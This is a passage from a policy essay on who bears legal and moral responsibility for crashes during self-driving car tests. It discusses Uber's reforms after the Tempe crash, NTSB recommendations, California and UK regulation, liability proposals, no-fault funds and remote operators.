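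Elish asks whether the role of safety driver is appropriate at all, given how badly people handle sudden handovers. That question matters as much to bystanders as to the drivers. The same limits of attention that excuse a driver whose mind wanders also weaken the company's justification for exposing the public to the test. A company contradicts itself if it tells regulators that its drivers make a test safe and then tells a court that nobody could have expected them to stay alert.

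A company can't justify exposing bystanders to a test by blaming the safety driver after a crash, because the bystanders needed protection beforehand. If the company can't show that its drivers catch most of the car's mistakes, it has to protect bystanders in other ways, such as lower speeds and independent emergency braking, or keep the car off public roads until the software needs less help.

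## Ways to divide responsibility for tests

Even good safety drivers miss some of a car's mistakes, so somebody has to be held responsible for any crashes that result. A company can make these crashes rarer by running its tests well. The law decides who pays or faces prosecution when one happens.

### What Uber changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. Each car carried two people, was limited to 25 mph and had Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The cars alerted drivers who looked away from the road, and Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours.

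Some of the less publicised changes moved work from the driver back to the machine. According to the NTSB, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so a car could reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The car also braked hard even when it could only soften a collision, not prevent it, so Uber no longer left the worst emergencies to the driver.

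Other changes made managers more accountable. When the camera detected that a driver had looked away for several seconds, a supervisor had to review the video and decide what to do. A supervisor who ignored repeated reports could no longer claim not to know about the problem. Uber set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager and made the people responsible for training and operational safety independent of the teams developing and testing the software. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

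Before the crash, Uber put its policies in a single booklet. Afterwards, each driver acknowledged the phone and disciplinary policies individually. This reform makes the rules clearer, but it could also make a driver easier to blame, because it gives the company a signed document to show a prosecutor.

None of the changes the board described committed Uber to defending a driver who followed procedure, or to accepting the blame itself. They were also voluntary, so they could disappear when the company's managers changed. In May 2019 Uber was planning a full safety management system, a formal way of finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. It expected this to take four to five years, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora.

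### What the safety board asked regulators to do

In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, to make every company testing an unfinished system on public roads submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA would then judge whether the company had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of its safety drivers. At the time, submission was voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or reject the assessments it received.

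The board asked Arizona to require each company to submit an application with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and of inattentive drivers. A group of experts would evaluate the plan before the state granted a permit. The board also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to do the same.

Such a plan would affect blame as well as safety. Uber had no specific legal duty to plan for inattention, which would have made the company harder to prosecute. If the state had approved a plan that included regular checks of cabin footage and made it binding, prosecutors could have compared Uber's conduct with the plan. Officials would also have borne some of the responsibility if they had approved a plan with one driver and no gaze alerts.

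The federal government has mostly collected data. NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, and companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Crash reports can reveal a dangerous system only after it has crashed, whereas the board wanted a review before testing began. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a national programme of safety reviews, but participation would have been voluntary.

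Arizona's governor changed the state's rules by an order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash. The order required a company testing with nobody in the car to state in writing that its vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could bring themselves to a safe stop, and were registered and insured. A company testing with a person in the car did not have to submit a statement. The NTSB found that the state had no process for checking these statements. In 2021, Arizona's legislature put rules on self-driving vehicles into statute, again focusing on vehicles without a human driver.

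### California holds both answerable

California has come closer to what the board recommended. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their vehicles and operations are safe. The January 2026 draft of the rules, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires a safety case for tests with a safety driver too, and allows the department to ask outside experts to help review it.

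If a test car runs a red light while driving itself, both the company and the driver may be responsible under California's rules. Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance, which in the draft covers any vehicle in autonomous mode, with or without someone at the wheel. If the officer thinks the car's driving presented a clear danger of injury, the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 24 hours. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV can then request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

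The driver has a separate duty to obey traffic law even while the software is driving. The older rule, California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, required drivers to monitor the vehicle actively and be able to take over. The 2026 draft adds that they must have "situational awareness" of the automated driving system and the vehicle. This is harder to meet, because a driver can watch the road carefully without realising what the software has got wrong.

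A driver may also lose more than the company from a minor violation. California does not accept test drivers with more than one violation point, and the company must immediately remove anyone who stops qualifying. If police also cited the driver for the car's mistakes, the driver could lose the job after the car ran two red lights.

Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now reduce the company's fleet, hours or area of operation, or order it to put test drivers back in its cars. Smaller penalties are easier to use, so companies may be penalised for faults that would not have justified closing a whole programme. The DMV has also held a company responsible for its drivers. According to the Assembly's briefing, the department suspended the permit of the Chinese developer Pony.ai over safety violations involving its test drivers.

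But California still lets companies decide whether to adopt most of Uber's reforms. The draft sections on test drivers limit hours for people testing heavy trucks but not cars, and they don't require gaze alerts or a second person. A company might have to address these in its safety case, which must cover operational safety. But a driver could more easily point to a specific limit when a manager asks for another hour.

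### Britain protects the passenger who need not watch

Companies can test in Britain without a permit. According to the November 2023 version of the UK government's *Code of Practice*, the law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, who is ready, able and willing to take control. Most of the rest of the code is guidance, and it resembles what Uber did after Tempe. It advises companies to consider a backup driver and limits on working hours, and to monitor drivers' awareness and record distraction.

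Under the code, the safety driver "is responsible for ensuring the safe operation of the vehicle at all times", in manual or automated mode, but responsibility for running a trial safely "always rests with those organising the trial". Both can be true if the driver is responsible for how they do the job and the organiser for whether the job is reasonable. The code does not explain how to apply this when a conscientious driver misses a fault in the fifth hour of a shift. Following the code does not guarantee protection from liability, but failing to follow it may count against someone in court. The government updated the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

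The 2023 code could also help a driver by improving the evidence. It recommends that recorders keep data from at least 30 seconds before an incident to 15 seconds after, and show who or what was controlling the vehicle. Police should be able to get this data immediately and understand it without complex analysis. In Tempe, police had depended on Uber to explain its technology. But even complete recorder data would not show that a manager had removed the second operator five months earlier.

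The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers much stronger protection to a "user-in-charge", someone sitting where they could take control of an authorised vehicle while it drives itself. With some exceptions, that person is not guilty of offences arising from how the vehicle is driven, such as running a red light. The government expects the full system to start in late 2027, according to *Automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Shoosmiths.

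This protection does not cover safety drivers in trials, because a prototype under test is not an authorised vehicle. The Act also counts a car as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately, and that monitoring is the safety driver's job.

If an authorised car hits a cyclist while its owner is answering emails, the owner may be immune, while a safety driver who was watching but reacted too late could be prosecuted. There is good reason to treat them differently, because the owner isn't required to watch and the safety driver has agreed to. But that is a reason to punish safety drivers who neglect the job, and a much weaker reason to leave those who do it properly without protection.

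### Making the company liable for the machine's driving

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2023 that the law treat an automated driving system as a "computer driver". The system would owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and its manufacturer would be liable if it drove negligently. A person in the car would become responsible again only after a proper handover. They suggest allowing at least ten seconds for this.

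Their proposal would make it easier for someone hurt by a test car to claim compensation. A careful human who had been tracking Elaine Herzberg for several seconds would have braked, so Uber would have been liable because its car did not. Her family would not have needed an expert to find the fault in the software.

Manufacturers can object that a machine may be safer than people overall and still occasionally make a mistake that no careful person would make. They would have to pay for those mistakes and get no credit for the crashes their machines prevented. But human drivers don't get that credit either. A driver who runs someone over can't use thirty years of careful driving as a defence to that person's claim.

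The proposal does less for safety drivers. At 44 mph a car covers nearly 200 metres in ten seconds, and a safety driver has to react in much less time, often with no alert. A car that could always give ten seconds' warning would hardly need a safety driver. The proposal also deals with negligence claims, which a testing company or its insurer would usually pay anyway, and it would not stop a prosecutor from charging the safety driver.

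### Prosecuting companies

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 shows how criminal law could deal with a test in which several managers each fell a little short. Prosecutors can make a case against the company without showing that any one manager is guilty of a crime. They must prove that the way the company managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. A jury may also consider whether the company's attitudes and practices encouraged the failure.

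This suits a case like Tempe better than a law that requires a single culprit, because the decisions about staffing, supervision and braking were more dangerous together than separately. Proving a gross breach would still be hard. A fine also punishes shareholders, most of whom had no say in how the company ran its tests.

A more serious objection is that companies may reveal less to investigators if they fear prosecution. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second largely because Uber gave it the data. One response is to punish concealment separately, as happened to Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. California withdrew the company's driverless permits amid claims that it had shown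 officials only the part of the crash video before the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise paid the fine for what it told the government, not for how its car drove. Still, the case went very differently from the one in Tempe because nobody was at the wheel of the Cruise car. Regulators had no safety driver to examine, so they turned to the company. Cruise drew so much attention even though a human driver had caused the first collision.

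### Compensation without proof of fault

A no-fault scheme pays injured people without first deciding who was to blame. Britain has something close to one for authorised self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, if such a car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The scheme does not cover test cars with safety drivers.

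A state could set up a similar fund for tests and charge companies for each mile. Suppose test cars kill one person every 10 million miles and the fund pays each family $5 million. The fund would need to charge 50 cents a mile, or about $4.5 million a year for the 9 million miles that companies tested in California in the year to November 2025. That is much less than it costs to develop a self-driving car. Families would get the money sooner, and nobody would have to portray the driver as careless to get it.

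A flat charge would cost a careless company as much per mile as a careful one, although the state could vary it according to each company's record. The evidence that lawsuits bring out, which Herzberg's family gave up when it settled with Uber, is harder to replace. If a fund replaced lawsuits, an independent body would therefore need to investigate each serious crash and publish its findings. The fund also wouldn't stop prosecutors from charging the driver with a crime.

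### Protecting drivers who follow procedure

The most direct way to help safety drivers is to promise that those who do the job properly will not face prosecution, dismissal or points on their licence for missing a software error. To qualify, drivers would have to be fit for work, within the permitted hours, watching the road and following their training. Footage from the cameras that already film many drivers could confirm most of this.

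American aviation has a limited version of this protection. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event was an accident or a crime. This encourages pilots to reveal mistakes that nobody else noticed, and a similar arrangement could help test companies learn about missed takeovers.

Immunity for everything safety drivers did would probably make them careless, at least about choices such as picking up a phone. Immunity that depends on following procedure would make them more careful about those choices, because a driver who picked up a phone would lose the immunity. Drivers whose minds wandered while they looked at the road would keep it, since a camera can't detect that reliably. This is reasonable, because the threat of punishment does little to stop a mind from wandering. Safety drivers also have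 non-legal reasons to be careful, including their own safety and the wish not to kill anyone.

Another objection is that companies write the procedures. If a driver had to follow every rule to qualify for protection, a company could take that protection away by writing rules nobody can keep. Uber, for example, required drivers to keep their hands hovering above the wheel for hours, which few people could do. A regulator would need to approve the conditions and exclude any that drivers can't meet. If a company tells drivers to delay taking over so that it can collect data, as a former Tesla manager alleges, drivers who obey should be protected and the company should be held responsible for the instruction.

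Such a rule would not have helped Vasquez if she was watching a programme. It might have helped if she was reading work messages, though probably not with her longest glance.

Families might also object that a bystander could die and nobody would be held responsible. That objection would be fair if protecting the driver were the only reform, but it is much weaker if the company is automatically liable for the car's driving and faces an independent investigation.

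### What changes when a person is on board

Regulators generally ask less of a company when there is a safety driver in the car:

| Place | With a safety driver | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, under the 2018 order | No statement to the state | Written statement of compliance |
| California, under the 2026 rules | Testing permit | A separate permit, 50,000 supervised miles for ordinary cars, notice to local authorities and a plan for emergency services |
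| Britain | No permit | Approval under the pilot scheme |

Britain opened its scheme for driverless services in 2026. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) calls it the first lawful route to fully driverless commercial operation there and describes its requirements as rigorous.

The lighter rules make sense if a safety driver reliably prevents crashes. But regulators assume this before anyone has shown that a particular company's drivers catch enough of its cars' mistakes. The company faces less scrutiny because it uses a safety driver, who is then the first person to face scrutiny after a crash.

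Abolishing safety drivers would not solve this problem while the software is immature. In Waymo's tests around Phoenix, safety drivers prevented well over half of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred, so removing them to spare them blame would have made other people on the road less safe. Requiring a person on board is therefore useful early in a programme, if the requirement comes with conditions that let the person do the job.

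California's mileage requirement is a weak test of whether a car is ready to drive without a safety driver. Kalra and Paddock's method implies that a car would have to drive about 80 times the required 50,000 miles without an injury to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. The decision to remove the driver therefore has to rest mainly on the company's safety case.

Putting a driver back in the car is also a doubtful remedy for some faults. In October 2021 a rounding error shut down the automated driving system in one of Pony.ai's cars, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. California revoked the company's permit and, according to the California State Assembly, later reinstated it on condition that the cars carried safety drivers. An alert driver might have steered away, but 2.5 seconds is not long for someone who first has to realize that the system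 has stopped. Pony.ai also corrected the error in its code, which was the better protection.

Some rules require a driver for reasons other than catching the software's mistakes, such as the private hire rule that keeps drivers in London's first robotaxis. If the software ever becomes good enough that those drivers seldom prevent a crash, the rule will mainly keep someone in the car who can be blamed for one.

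### Remote operators

A company that takes the driver out of the car usually keeps people in an office to help the car. Whether this reduces the problem depends on what those people do.

Remote assistants, who advise the car but don't drive it, are too slow to catch a sudden mistake, and California's rules don't rely on them to do so. Staff must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, but a car at 25 mph travels about 335 metres in that time. If the software fails to notice a pedestrian, the assistant has no chance to intervene, so blame naturally goes to the company. In this respect, removing the safety driver removes a moral crumple zone.

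Remote assistants can be blamed for bad advice instead. If a car sends a request to pass a stopped lorry and the assistant approves it without seeing the cyclist behind the lorry, the assistant has contributed to the crash. But the company chose the camera views, worded the request, and decided how many cars each assistant had to help. A report that mentions only a "remote operator error" would omit those decisions.

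Remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time, are in a much more similar position to safety drivers, and arguably a worse one. They see the road through cameras and can't feel the car move. If the connection adds a fifth of a second, a car at 25 mph travels another 2.2 metres before it responds, which can be the difference between stopping in time and hitting someone. Under Britain's 2023 code, a remote operator in a trial still has the same responsibility for safe operation as a driver in the car. But the company is expected to make sure that remote control is as safe as having someone inside, and to record delays and remote commands. Without those records, no one could tell whether an operator braked late or braked in time over a slow connection.

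California's draft requires a company to explain how it will assess and reduce the risk of fatigue among its remote drivers, but not among the people who test cars from the driver's seat. The requirement would make at least as much sense for them, since they spend hours watching a car drive itself.

Britain's 2024 Act requires a licensed operator, normally a company, to oversee vehicles that travel with nobody in charge inside and to deal with problems. A regulator can then hold an organisation responsible for staffing, training and equipment, no matter who was monitoring the vehicle when it crashed. This is a better model for tests than a code that makes the individual responsible at all times. It would not excuse a remote driver who was watching television, but investigators would have a reason to ask who had arranged the shift.
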